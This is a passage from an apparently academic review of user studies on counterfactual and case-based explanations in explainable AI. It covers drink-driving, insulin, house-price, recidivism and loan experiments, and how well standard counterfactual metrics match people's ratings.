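By 2021, few researchers had tested whether their counterfactuals helped people. In a survey that year of 100 methods from 117 papers, 36 papers (31%) included a user study, but only 25 (21%) tested a particular method on people. Only 7% of the methods had user studies that addressed their specific properties. Many of the studies also had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics. Miller had criticized XAI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and the designers of counterfactual methods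 mostly relied on theirs too.

### Predicting what the system will do

Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict an AI system's decisions in new cases. *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2023) used an imaginary app, SafeLimit, that decides whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. It calculates blood alcohol with a standard formula from the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether their stomach is full or empty.

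In the first experiment, 127 people judged 40 drinkers and learned the app's verdict after each one. A third of them also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another third read a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." The control group read only a description of the outcome ("John is over the limit"). Everyone then judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations. At the end, they rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app on scales from 8 to 40.

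| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, but the gain was small, fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. The causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others. These results only weakly support Byrne's theory, because the counterfactuals offered extra information as well as a different form. "3 units instead of 4" gives the reader a second value and its result, while "because he drank 4 units" only repeats the value already on the screen.

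The kind of feature mattered more than the kind of explanation. People predicted better when the question concerned a categorical feature (gender or stomach fullness) than a continuous one (weight, units or drinking time). They improved between the two phases only on the categorical features. The control group showed the same pattern, so the improvement probably came from practice rather than the explanations.

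Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of values a feature can take may matter more than whether it is continuous. In the experiment, drinking time took 60 different values and weight took 36, but gender and stomach fullness took only two each. When a feature has two values, a counterfactual covers the only alternative, such as a full stomach instead of an empty one. But a reader who learns that a 75 kg man would have been under the limit at 90 kg still doesn't know whether he would have been under it at 80 or 85.

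Two further experiments, with 136 and 211 people, supported this idea. When Warren and colleagues made the continuous features binary, people predicted more accurately. However, methods such as DiCE do not prioritize categorical features when choosing what to change. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), concludes from the three experiments that counterfactuals improve understanding and are slightly better than causal explanations.

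Byrne and a colleague then compared the two forms more closely, using explanations that left out the specific values. A counterfactual might be "Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more", and the matching causal explanation "Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units". They also added a second app, ChemSafe, which decided whether chemicals were safe to handle. It used the same cases and logic as SafeLimit but gave the features unfamiliar technical names.

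In the first experiment, 177 people read 16 explained cases and then predicted the app's verdict in 16 new ones. They were equally accurate with counterfactual and causal explanations. Familiarity with the topic made a much larger difference. People were right 66% of the time about drinkers and 56% of the time about chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. All the cases were close to the decision boundary, which made them hard to predict.

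#### Rules and ranges

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested explanations for an imaginary system that advises people with diabetes on their insulin dose. One group received rules that included a counterfactual. For instance, the system might advise a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and add that it would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. A second group received two past situations, one with the same advice and one with different advice. A third received no explanation. Each group had 15 people, none of whom had diabetes.

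After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and picked the factor that had decided it. The rules helped people identify the deciding factor, but not predict the advice. The pairs of examples did not significantly help with either. Many participants struggled to apply the explanations to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

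Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) used a real model with more features in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. They asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a random forest that used ten features. One group received no explanations, and another received SHAP scores. A third received counterfactuals with a single value for each feature, such as a house with a slightly smaller living area that the model would value at €50,000 less. The fourth received interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. For the loan applicant, a single-point counterfactual might be a loan of 17.5, and an interval counterfactual a loan of between 15 and 17.5.

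In one part of the experiment, participants predicted the AI's valuation of each of 20 houses. They saw the real valuation and the explanation only after they answered. None of the explanations, including the intervals, made their predictions significantly better than the control group's. A range covers more of the model's behaviour than a single point, but it describes only the area around one counterfactual for one house.

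### Deciding for oneself

People often use an AI's output to make their own decisions, and counterfactuals might help with this even if they don't help people predict the AI. Byrne and her colleague tested this with another 173 people. The task was the same as before, except that participants imagined the new cases were about themselves and chose whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it agreed with the app.

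This time the counterfactual group was more accurate overall than the causal group. It was about 15 percentage points more accurate when the action was safe, but about 8 points less accurate when the action was unsafe.

Byrne and her colleague suggest that an explanation is most effective when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual mentions it when the real outcome was good ("he would have been over the limit if…"), and a causal explanation mentions it when the real outcome was bad ("he was over the limit because…"). If they are right, this is a problem for the standard argument, because the usual examples of counterfactual explanations concern bad outcomes, such as refused loans.

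The results also have a simpler interpretation. Participants had only two options, so the counterfactual group's higher accuracy in the safe cases and lower accuracy in the unsafe cases both mean that it chose to drive or handle the chemical more often. Some of its higher accuracy may reflect a greater willingness to take the risk rather than a better sense of when it was safe. In *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* (2024), Byrne notes that counterfactuals can influence people's choices between safe and risky options.

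In a second experiment, another 45 people chose insulin doses while they could see the system's advice, which was wrong a third of the time. Explaining the advice with rules or pairs of examples did not lead to significantly more correct doses than giving the advice alone.

In the house-price experiment, participants also estimated the true prices of 20 houses while they could see the AI's valuations and the explanations. The interval group made significantly smaller errors than the control group, while the single-point group's improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.079). That difference in significance is not evidence that intervals are better than single points, and the results do not support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior. On a standardized scale, intervals reduced the error by about 0.16 and single points by about 0.12, and no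 kind of explanation differed significantly from another.

Intervals may also have helped people use the AI's valuation without helping them understand the model. The valuation was visible during this task, so people could have become more accurate just by staying closer to it. Intervals did not improve people's predictions of the AI's valuations, which supports this explanation.

### Liking, trusting and following

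Counterfactuals do better when people rate them than when people are tested on their predictions. In the first SafeLimit experiment, the counterfactual group was significantly more satisfied than the causal group and trusted the app more, but did not make significantly better predictions. Neither satisfaction nor trust was significantly higher than in the control group, which received no explanations. The difference in ratings between the counterfactual and causal groups may therefore partly reflect a dislike of causal explanations. "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units" probably seemed unhelpful to people who could already see how much he had drunk.

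Byrne and her colleague asked people to rate each explanation as they read it, instead of giving an overall opinion at the end. In their first experiment, people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, even though both led to equally accurate predictions. When people made their own decisions, the preference was weaker and not quite statistically significant.

Van der Waa and colleagues also found that people who received rules reported a better understanding of the insulin system than people who received no explanation did. But across all participants, how well people thought they understood the system was practically uncorrelated with how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007).

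Other evidence suggests that people do not always prefer counterfactuals. Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people six puzzling situations in automated buildings, such as a locked meeting room. For each one, participants ranked a causal explanation ("the door is locked because it is before 8:30"), a counterfactual ("the door would be open if it was not before 8:30") and no explanation. Causal explanations came first slightly more often than counterfactuals, but also came last more often, so neither was a clear favourite.

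Participants rated the language of the causal explanations as much clearer than that of the counterfactuals (4.24 against 2.94 on a five-point scale), but found the content about equally useful (3.53 against 3.65). They tended to prefer causal explanations when time was short, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change something and could. This fits Byrne's view that counterfactuals contain more information but take more effort to understand. However, the study was very small, and Trapp and colleagues recruited the participants through personal contacts. They also did not test whether either kind of explanation helped people to understand the system.

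In some of the situations, the causal and counterfactual explanations also mentioned different facts. For example, one causal explanation was that the lights were at 70% because only one person was in the room. The counterfactual was that they would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector. People could have preferred one explanation because of the facts it mentioned, regardless of whether it was counterfactual.

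#### Reliance

Some researchers measure trust by what people do. In the second insulin experiment, people who saw either kind of explanation followed the system's advice more often than the control group did. The explanations seem to have persuaded people more than they informed them, since a third of the advice was wrong and people's decisions did not become significantly more accurate.

In the last part of the house-price experiment, participants chose whether to submit their own estimate or let the AI estimate the price. Those who had received intervals chose the AI significantly more often than the control group, but those who had received single points did not. The difference between the interval and control groups disappeared when Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten features.

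Relying on the AI was generally sensible, since participants tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates. But the experiment used only one model, which was moderately accurate. Intervals might make people rely just as readily on a bad model.

### When the system is wrong

Explanations are especially valuable when a model is faulty, because they could reveal the fault. Byrne and her colleague ran two more experiments, with 184 and 186 people, in which they reversed every verdict of SafeLimit and ChemSafe and changed the explanations to match. The drink-driving app's explanation might now be that someone was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. In one experiment participants predicted the app's verdicts, and in the other they made their own decisions.

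Counterfactuals had no significant advantage over causal explanations in helpfulness or accuracy in either experiment. People gave low ratings to the explanations about alcohol, which contradicted what they knew, and higher ratings to those about chemicals, where they could not spot the error.

People correctly predicted SafeLimit's reversed verdicts only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They had just read 16 explained examples of the app's decisions, but they still seem to have predicted what a correct app would decide. For ChemSafe, they were right 52% of the time. They didn't learn how the faulty model worked from either kind of explanation.

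## Do people judge and decide better with factual or counterfactual cases?

Most of the experiments in the previous section compared counterfactuals with causal statements, feature scores or no explanation. They did not test similar cases with the same outcome, so they cannot show whether counterfactuals work better than those cases. Only a few experiments have tested both kinds of explanation. Some measured how fair or convincing people found the explanations, and others measured how well people made decisions with them.

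### Judging whether a decision is fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, asked people in Britain to judge imaginary automated decisions, such as refusing someone a loan or freezing a bank account. Every decision went against the person concerned. In one example, an insurer's computer denies its cheapest rate to Sarah, who is 35 and drives 800 miles a month, 20% of it at night. The two relevant explanations were:

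- **Factual:** A similar customer, Claire, was 38, drove 850 miles a month and made 25% of her trips at night. She had an accident in the following year.
- **Counterfactual:** Sarah would have qualified if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night, or if she had driven 700 miles a month or less.

One other kind of explanation listed the influence of each factor, and another gave statistics about people of the same age, gender and so on. Participants rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and used appropriate factors, and whether the person deserved the outcome.

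In the first online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 decisions and saw only one kind of explanation, or none. The kind of explanation made little difference to their ratings. In the second, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same applicant, each with a different kind of explanation. With the similar case, people consistently thought the process less fair and the factors less appropriate than with the counterfactual. In the loan examples, they also thought the outcome less deserved.

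The preference for counterfactuals therefore appeared mainly when people could compare the explanations directly. Someone who applies to one bank will usually see only one kind of explanation, but Binns and colleagues point out that people who approach several lenders may well see more than one.

Interviews with another 19 people suggest why similar cases did badly. One participant objected that an employee called Jing might do well after a promotion even though a similar employee, Joel, had not. Many disliked the idea of judging a person by statistics about others, and the wording of the factual explanations drew attention to this, since it described the decision as based on thousands of similar cases. By contrast, one participant approved of a lender that told a refused applicant how much more income he needed, because it would "reject him, but give him alternatives". However, one person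 found the exact thresholds in counterfactuals arbitrary, and participants tended to think an outcome was undeserved if the suggested change was unrealistic.

The two explanations of Sarah's insurance also differ in more than their outcomes. The factual explanation cited Claire, who drove more than Sarah and made more of her trips at night, so Sarah could reasonably think herself the safer driver. A customer who drove less than Sarah and still had an accident would have been a more convincing precedent. Bridge and Cummins looked for like cases of this kind, closer to the decision boundary. The counterfactual explanation gave two thresholds and no case. The experiment shows that people preferred two thresholds to one rather weak precedent, but this does not show that they prefer unlike cases to like ones.

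#### A real model with a known bias

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested the same four kinds of explanation on a real model's predictions. The model used the COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend, based on their age, race, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. Each of 160 participants in the United States saw one kind of explanation for six defendants, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the software had made each prediction fairly.

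The counterfactual explanations listed any change to a single feature that would reverse the prediction. For example, one stated that if Nolan had been white, the model would have predicted that he was not likely to reoffend. The model used few features, so many defendants had identical records, and the case-based explanations often gave a percentage instead of describing a case. They reported what percentage of the identical defendants had the predicted outcome, and described the nearest neighbour only when there was no exact match.

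These percentages contain both factual and counterfactual evidence, because if 60% of identical defendants reoffended, 40% did not. A single nearest like neighbour (NLN) would have shown only one of those outcomes.

Dodge and colleagues conclude that people see case-based explanations as generally less fair, but their evidence is weak. The difference appeared only after they adjusted for participants' views on machine learning and on the use of race. Even then, case-based explanations scored marginally lower than the lists of influences (p = 0.06) and the demographic statistics (p = 0.08). Dodge and colleagues report no such difference between case-based and counterfactual explanations.

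A low fairness rating can also be a good result, because some of the predictions were unfair. Dodge and colleagues deliberately included defendants whose prediction would change if only their race changed. The original model's average confidence in these predictions was 52%, barely above chance. If a case-based explanation shows that the evidence is evenly split, people should rate the prediction as less fair.

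To test whether explanations expose this kind of unfairness, the researchers compared the ratings for these defendants with the ratings for the others. The gap was significantly wider with counterfactuals than with lists of influences (p = 0.02). It was also wider with case-based explanations, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Counterfactuals exposed the role of race most effectively, presumably because they mentioned it explicitly. But they lowered the ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of the participants considered it fair or had no strong view.

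Dodge and colleagues also warn more generally that cases may not explain how a model works, though they accept that cases are easy to understand and good at justifying a decision. They consider case-based explanations the least "sound" of the four kinds, meaning the least faithful to the model. This is a fair criticism of their setup, because their model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and does not use similar defendants. It does not apply to a case-based classifier, which determines its output from neighbouring cases, and it applies less to a twin system.

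#### Different preferences in different situations

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, come closer to comparing a like case with an unlike one. They asked 698 people to rank six short explanations of algorithmic decisions in several scenarios. Two described cases with the same outcome, and one described a person with the opposite outcome. Contrastive explanations were not the favourite overall. Preferences varied with the scenario and the person, so it is hard to generalize from experiments that use only loans or only criminal justice.

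### Adding an unlike case to a like one

A system can present the nearest unlike neighbour (NUN) beside the NLN, so that the user can see where the precedent stops applying. Two experiments with case-based systems tested whether the extra case helps.

Gates and colleagues describe the earlier study, which Doyle and colleagues published in 2006. Participants received recommendations in three areas: whether to admit or discharge patients with bronchiolitis (a lung infection), what advice an online clinic should give, and whether drinkers were over the limit. Each recommendation came with a similar past case, a text on the points for and against it, and a measure of confidence. People found the cases useful in all three areas. Adding a NUN had little effect overall, but it helped when people thought the recommendation was wrong.

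Gates and colleagues expected better results from the NUN in their own experiment, *Cases are King*. Their system used 85 real drinkers from the Dublin pub data to predict whether another drinker was over the limit. In each of 12 trials, participants entered a drinker's details and received a prediction with one of four explanations:

- the NLN alone
- the NLN with a table of its similarities to the new drinker and its differences
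- the NLN with the same comparison in sentences
- the NLN with the NUN

The 89 people who completed the experiment saw each explanation three times. They rated how good the information was for assessing the system's decision, how convincing it was, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

The pair of cases did worst. It was significantly less convincing than the NLN alone (p = 0.026) and inspired significantly less trust (p = 0.032). People also rated its information as worse, but this difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for wrong predictions and for how similar the nearest case was (p = 0.023). After that adjustment, all three differences were between about 0.25 and 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Among people who used an ordinary form to enter the details, 46% gave higher trust ratings to the NLN alone, 31% to the pair, and the rest rated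 them equally.

The other additions to the NLN made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether people filled in a form or answered questions that gradually narrowed the search. Gates and colleagues conclude that most of the explanation comes from the case itself.

But the lower ratings do not necessarily mean the NUN made the explanation worse. The researchers chose the drinkers so that about half the predictions would be wrong, and did not tell the participants this. There were only two possible outcomes, so whenever the NLN supported a wrong prediction, the NUN had the correct outcome. In those trials, a good explanation should have made the prediction less convincing. The doubtful approval E in the loan example was a similarly useful warning.

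Gates and colleagues adjusted their results for wrong predictions, but this removes only the general effect of errors on the ratings. To find out whether the NUN helped people notice errors, they would need to compare its effect on right predictions with its effect on wrong ones. The NUN would be an excellent explanation if it lowered trust only in wrong predictions, but if it lowered trust equally in both, it only made people more doubtful.

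The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that two cases with opposite outcomes are less convincing than one case that agrees with the prediction. It does not show whether people find an unlike case less convincing than a like one, because no group saw a NUN alone. The participants were also unusual, since 90% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Gates and colleagues suggest that experts in a more complicated field might make better use of the contrast between the two cases.

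### Making decisions with an AI's help

Ratings do not show whether an explanation helps people make good decisions, which requires accepting an AI system's correct predictions and rejecting its mistakes. Accepting the mistakes as well is called over-reliance.

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested both nearest neighbours and counterfactuals on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. Each person made 32 predictions and could revise each one after seeing the AI's prediction. A control group saw no explanations. Other groups saw nearest neighbours, counterfactuals or one of two kinds of feature score.

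The researchers tested whether each kind of explanation helped people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it only when it was right. The results depended heavily on the task. In a pilot study, 83% of participants reported knowing more about reoffending than about forests. On tasks that people know little about, many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims, according to the expanded version of the research, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022). On more familiar tasks, feature contribution, a score for how much each feature counted for or against a particular prediction, was the most successful explanation, ahead of both kinds of case.

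#### Three neighbours or three counterfactuals

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared two displays that looked almost the same. They asked 288 people to act as loan officers and decide whether to approve applications described by 11 features. One group worked without AI. The other five groups saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy, and four of them also received an explanation.

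The example-based group saw the three past applications closest to the current one. The counterfactual group saw three synthetic applications from DiCE, which searches for a diverse set of counterfactuals. Both displays highlighted the values that differed from the current application. The other two explanations were SHAP scores and if-then rules.

After eight practice applications with feedback, participants judged eight more without it and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. The AI predicted five of these eight correctly (62.5%). The groups with AI help were right about 52% of the time on average, so they would have done better by accepting every prediction.

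Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy but that people found them less understandable. The evidence for both findings is weaker than this suggests. In the main analysis, the improvement was equivalent to raising a 50% chance of a correct decision to about 60%. Its p-value of 0.0149 missed the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance because they were testing several hypotheses. They had also predicted that SHAP scores, not counterfactuals, would do best. The effect of counterfactuals did meet the threshold in a later, exploratory analysis that accounted for whether the AI was right (p = 0.0015).

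That later analysis, read in the usual way, suggests that counterfactuals substantially improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, by helping them reject bad advice, and made almost no difference when it was right. Two of its results seem to conflict, because counterfactuals appeared to make people both agree more with the AI and decide less accurately when it was right. They cannot both be true, since agreeing with a correct prediction means making the correct decision. Both figures probably measure how the effect of counterfactuals differed between right and wrong predictions.

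The three similar applications had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or the difficulty of the task. But Cau and Spano did not directly test whether the counterfactual group was more accurate than the example-based group, so the results suggest, but do not establish, an advantage for counterfactuals over similar cases.

People rated counterfactuals significantly less understandable than SHAP scores (p = 0.0152), but there was no significant difference in understandability between counterfactuals and similar cases. In written comments, eleven people described the similar cases as quick and easy to use, while another eleven said they lacked detail or were hard to trust. Six people praised the counterfactuals and six criticized them.

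The design may also have weakened the similar cases in two ways. First, the system did not separate neighbours by outcome, so the three applications could include both approvals and refusals. Cau and Spano expected people to follow the majority of the three instead of studying each one. Second, each past application came with the AI's prediction instead of the actual decision, which was in the data. This removed what Nugent and Cunningham saw as the great strength of cases, because a loan officer who doubts the AI gains little from seeing three more of its predictions.

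### The best evidence for similar cases

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey reported the classic result in favour of similar cases in 2003. As Gates and colleagues describe the experiment, people saw predictions about whether drinkers were over the limit, accompanied by a past case, a rule or no explanation, and rated how convincing each prediction was. They found predictions with cases clearly more convincing than those with rules, which fits what Nugent and Cunningham expected, but a convincing explanation helps only if the prediction is right.

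*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* reports one of the more recent experiments on whether similar cases improve decisions. In it, 501 people picked mushrooms with help from an AI that identified them. One group saw the nearest examples, another saw heat maps of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, and a third saw visual concepts the AI had detected. The nearest examples improved people's decisions the most, though the effects varied by mushroom. Explanations worked especially well when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong identification or trust a correct one.

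This kind of explanation works well with photographs because a person can compare a mushroom with several others at a glance and may notice a difference that the AI has missed. Comparing four loan applications with 11 features each takes much longer, and most people do not know which differences matter.

Similar cases have also done well with tabular data. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people decide when to override an AI. According to Cau and Spano's summary, when the AI was right, people who saw similar examples predicted others' incomes more accurately than people without AI, though some of this improvement could have come from the AI's prediction rather than the examples. When the AI was wrong, feature scores tended to increase over-reliance.

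Kenny, Keane and colleagues found another possible benefit in experiments with 184 people. According to Gates and colleagues, cases mainly affected how people understood the system's mistakes. This fits the earlier example of the misclassified handwritten "6", whose nearest like cases made the error understandable. Understanding why a system made a mistake is useful to an engineer but is a different skill from predicting its next decision.

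These experiments show that similar cases can work better than rules, heat maps or feature scores, but none of them compared similar cases with counterfactuals.

#### When a similar case misleads

Similar cases can also encourage over-reliance. Cau and Spano describe an earlier experiment by Cau and colleagues in which people made stock-trading decisions. When the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more often when shown examples than when shown feature scores or rules.

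One possible reason is that an NLN always supports the AI's decision, even when that decision is wrong. An explanation that includes only like cases therefore leaves out any closer case with a different outcome, which would warn people that the decision may be wrong.

A NUN always supports the opposite decision, so on its own it could mislead people toward that decision unless they consider how far it is from the query. With most of the displays in these experiments, people had to judge that distance themselves.

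### Why do the results differ?

The experiments seem to disagree partly because they tested different things under the same names. The table shows what four of them used as factual and counterfactual cases.

| Experiment | Similar case | Counterfactual | Participants judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | One invented customer | Two thresholds | The treatment of someone else |
| Dodge and colleagues | Usually a percentage of identical defendants | A change to one feature | The fairness of a prediction |
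| Gates and colleagues | One real drinker | A second real drinker, beside the first | The quality of an explanation |
| Cau and Spano | Three real applications with predicted outcomes | Three synthetic applications | The application itself |

Only Gates and colleagues used a real NUN, and they always paired it with an NLN. The results for thresholds and synthetic applications may not carry over to real unlike cases. A threshold gives a precise limit, while a real unlike case often differs from the query in several features.

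The person's role probably matters too. A refused applicant wants to know what would change the decision, and she cannot learn that from a similar refusal. A loan officer has to decide whether the AI is right. Knowing whether similar borrowers repaid their loans can be valuable here, because that evidence does not come from the AI. A synthetic counterfactual has no real outcome, only another prediction, but it shows what the AI's decision depends on. This can still help an officer who sees that the decision depends on something irrelevant.

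Tasks also differ in what counts as an outcome. A breathalyser reading or the species of a mushroom is a fact, so a similar past example is good evidence about the new one. A loan refusal is a decision, and the bank never learns whether applicant A would have repaid. A's refusal therefore shows that the bank is consistent, but not that it decided correctly. This may help explain why similar cases have worked well in the breathalyser and mushroom tasks and less well in loan tasks. In the insurance task, Claire's accident was a fact, but participants doubted that it was fair to judge Sarah by what had happened to someone else.

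Finally, the ratings and the decisions measure different qualities. Participants in Gates and colleagues' study found a like case more convincing when it was shown without an unlike one. Cau and Spano's results suggest that counterfactuals helped people reject wrong predictions. These findings are compatible because an explanation that makes people doubt the AI will seem less convincing but can still lead to better decisions.

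A fairer test would draw both kinds of case from the same case base, with real outcomes and the same layout. One group would see only the nearest like case, another only the nearest unlike case, and a third both. The researchers would compare the groups' decisions separately for the model's right and wrong predictions.

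## Which counterfactuals do people find useful?

Designers of counterfactual methods usually evaluate them with computed scores, and proximity and sparsity are among the most common. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 25 papers that measure how small a counterfactual's changes are. It justifies this measure by saying that minimal changes make counterfactuals understandable and believable. Researchers have tested this claim by asking people to choose between counterfactuals, rate them, learn from them and make their own.

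### How many features should change?

Keane and Smyth's limit of two changed features rests on research into how people learn categories. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020) provide more direct evidence. They asked 164 people to evaluate explanations from several XAI methods. According to Warren, Smyth and Keane, in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, this study showed that people prefer counterfactuals with two or three changes. If so, the sparsest counterfactual is not necessarily the best. Förster and colleagues themselves, however, conclude that explanations should above all be concrete, coherent and relevant.

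The loan applicant from the earlier sections (income 40, loan 20, 2 years in the job) could get a loan by earning 45, or by earning 42.5 and asking for 18.75. The first option is sparser, but he may find two smaller changes easier than one large one.

An explanation can also seem too simple. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. Participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. Dissatisfied ratings were more common at both ends of the scale. Domnich and colleagues also report that complexity was nearly independent of the other qualities, but their factor analysis measures linear relationships and could easily miss those involving a quality that is best in the middle of its scale.

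The two strongest predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether a person could make the suggested changes) and trust that the changes would work. Each rater scored every quality as well as overall satisfaction, so liking an explanation in general could have raised all the scores together. Still, the number of changed features does not determine either feasibility or trust.

### Do people choose the nearest counterfactual?

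*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) tested with 362 people whether smaller changes make recourse more acceptable. Participants' willingness to accept a suggestion did not correlate with its proximity or sparsity, according to the summary in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025).

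Choudhury and colleagues then ran a pilot study. Twenty people imagined that a bank had refused them a loan and chose between two sets of changes that would reverse the decision. They picked the nearer one in 63.81% of cases.

This figure should be compared with the 50% that random choices would give, and it depends on the alternatives participants were offered. The researchers had estimated how hard each feature is to change, and selected pairs in which one option was nearer and the other was easier by their estimates. Plain distance therefore predicted participants' choices better than the estimated effort did. One participant, for example, preferred moving from a private employer to the government over borrowing less, which contradicted the estimates. Participants also disagreed with each other. When they ranked the features by how they felt about changing them, one put credit score next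 to the loan amount and another put the two at opposite ends.

In the main study, 41 people each took part in two interviews. In the first, they made 25 choices between pairs of counterfactuals, and a statistical model estimated from these choices how difficult each person found each feature to change. In the second, they saw 15 new pairs, in which one option was nearer and the other was easier for them according to those estimates. They chose the easier option 80.2% of the time.

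The interviewer also made some of the suggested changes larger, step by step, until the participant refused. One person refused any target credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out raising their income by more than 20% because that would mean changing jobs. Rounding the numbers made no difference, as people chose a rounded figure, such as an income of $5,500, over a precise one, such as $5,257.29, about half the time.

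#### A two-stage model of choice

Choudhury and colleagues propose that people choose in two stages:

1. They reject any counterfactual that changes a feature by more than they are willing to accept.
2. From the rest, they choose the one with the lowest personal cost. This is the weighted distance from the search for neighbours, except that each weight now measures how hard the person finds it to change that feature.

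The model can break the three-way tie in the loan example, where a loan of 17.5, an income of 45 and a third year in the job were all at a distance of 0.5. Suppose the applicant needs at least 18, and finds it three times as hard to raise his income as to stay in his job. The first stage rules out the loan of 17.5. In the second, the higher income has a difficulty of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the extra year has a difficulty of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so he waits. Someone with identical data who needs money this month would not wait, and might take the smaller loan.

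The model correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.37%), a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The choices came from the same interviews that inspired the model, and Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that it may fit them too closely. The result applies only to the second stage, because the researchers left out every choice in which a participant found one or both options unacceptable. The evidence for the first stage comes from what participants told the interviewer.

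Personal weights also matter for real unlike cases. In the loan example, a weight of 4 on the loan amount made C, who borrowed the full 20, the nearest unlike neighbour instead of B. That was questionable when the weight reflected the bank's priorities. But if the weight reflects that the applicant cannot manage with a smaller loan, C is the better case to show him. A system could therefore use the model's weights to find the like case and the applicant's own weights to find the unlike one.

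Few systems can do this yet. According to *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), most methods still assume that one measure of cost suits everyone. The method in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adapts to each person's preferences, but it was tested on simulated preferences because real data were not available. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) proposes using language models instead of people to assess costs. A language model's assessment might reflect that a degree usually takes longer than a pay rise, but without information about the applicant's circumstances, it could repeat the mistake of the pilot study.

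### Do the standard scores match people's ratings?

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven standard metrics with ratings from 167 people. They used 85 counterfactuals about whether mushrooms were poisonous, how obese people were and whether patients had heart disease. About 24 people rated each counterfactual for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. They averaged the five ratings because people who rated one quality highly tended to rate the others highly too.

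Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one of the seven scores correlated significantly with the average rating. This was the trust score, which measures how firmly a counterfactual sits among real cases of its new class:

trust score = distance to the nearest cases of any other class / distance to the nearest cases of its own class

For the loan of 17.5, the nearest granted application is B, at a distance of 0.5, and the nearest refused one is A, at 0.7. With one neighbour from each class, the trust score would be 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. Liedeker and colleagues used three neighbours and found a correlation of 0.307 between the trust score and people's ratings, so the score accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six scores, including proximity and sparsity, had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value.

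The overall figures conceal large differences between the datasets:

| Dataset | Scores that correlated with some of the ratings | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Number of changes, distance from the query, distance from real data, diversity of the changed features | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | Diversity of the changed features, trust score, share of the important features changed | 0.37 to 0.52 |
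| Heart disease | None | – |

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. The direction of these effects is uncertain because participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the researchers do not mention reversing it. If they did not reverse it, the negative correlations for mushrooms would mean that people preferred more changes. The overall correlations are weak either way.

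Combining the scores did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with several kinds of predictive model, and most predictions were worse than guessing the average rating. In the example they examine most closely, satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the best combination explained 33% of the variation. That is probably an overestimate, because it is the best of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals.

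With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects. All the counterfactuals came from one method, which already favours points that are close to the query and typical of the new class. Proximity might matter more if people also saw very distant counterfactuals. Still, the results show that a slightly better proximity score is poor evidence that people will like a counterfactual more.

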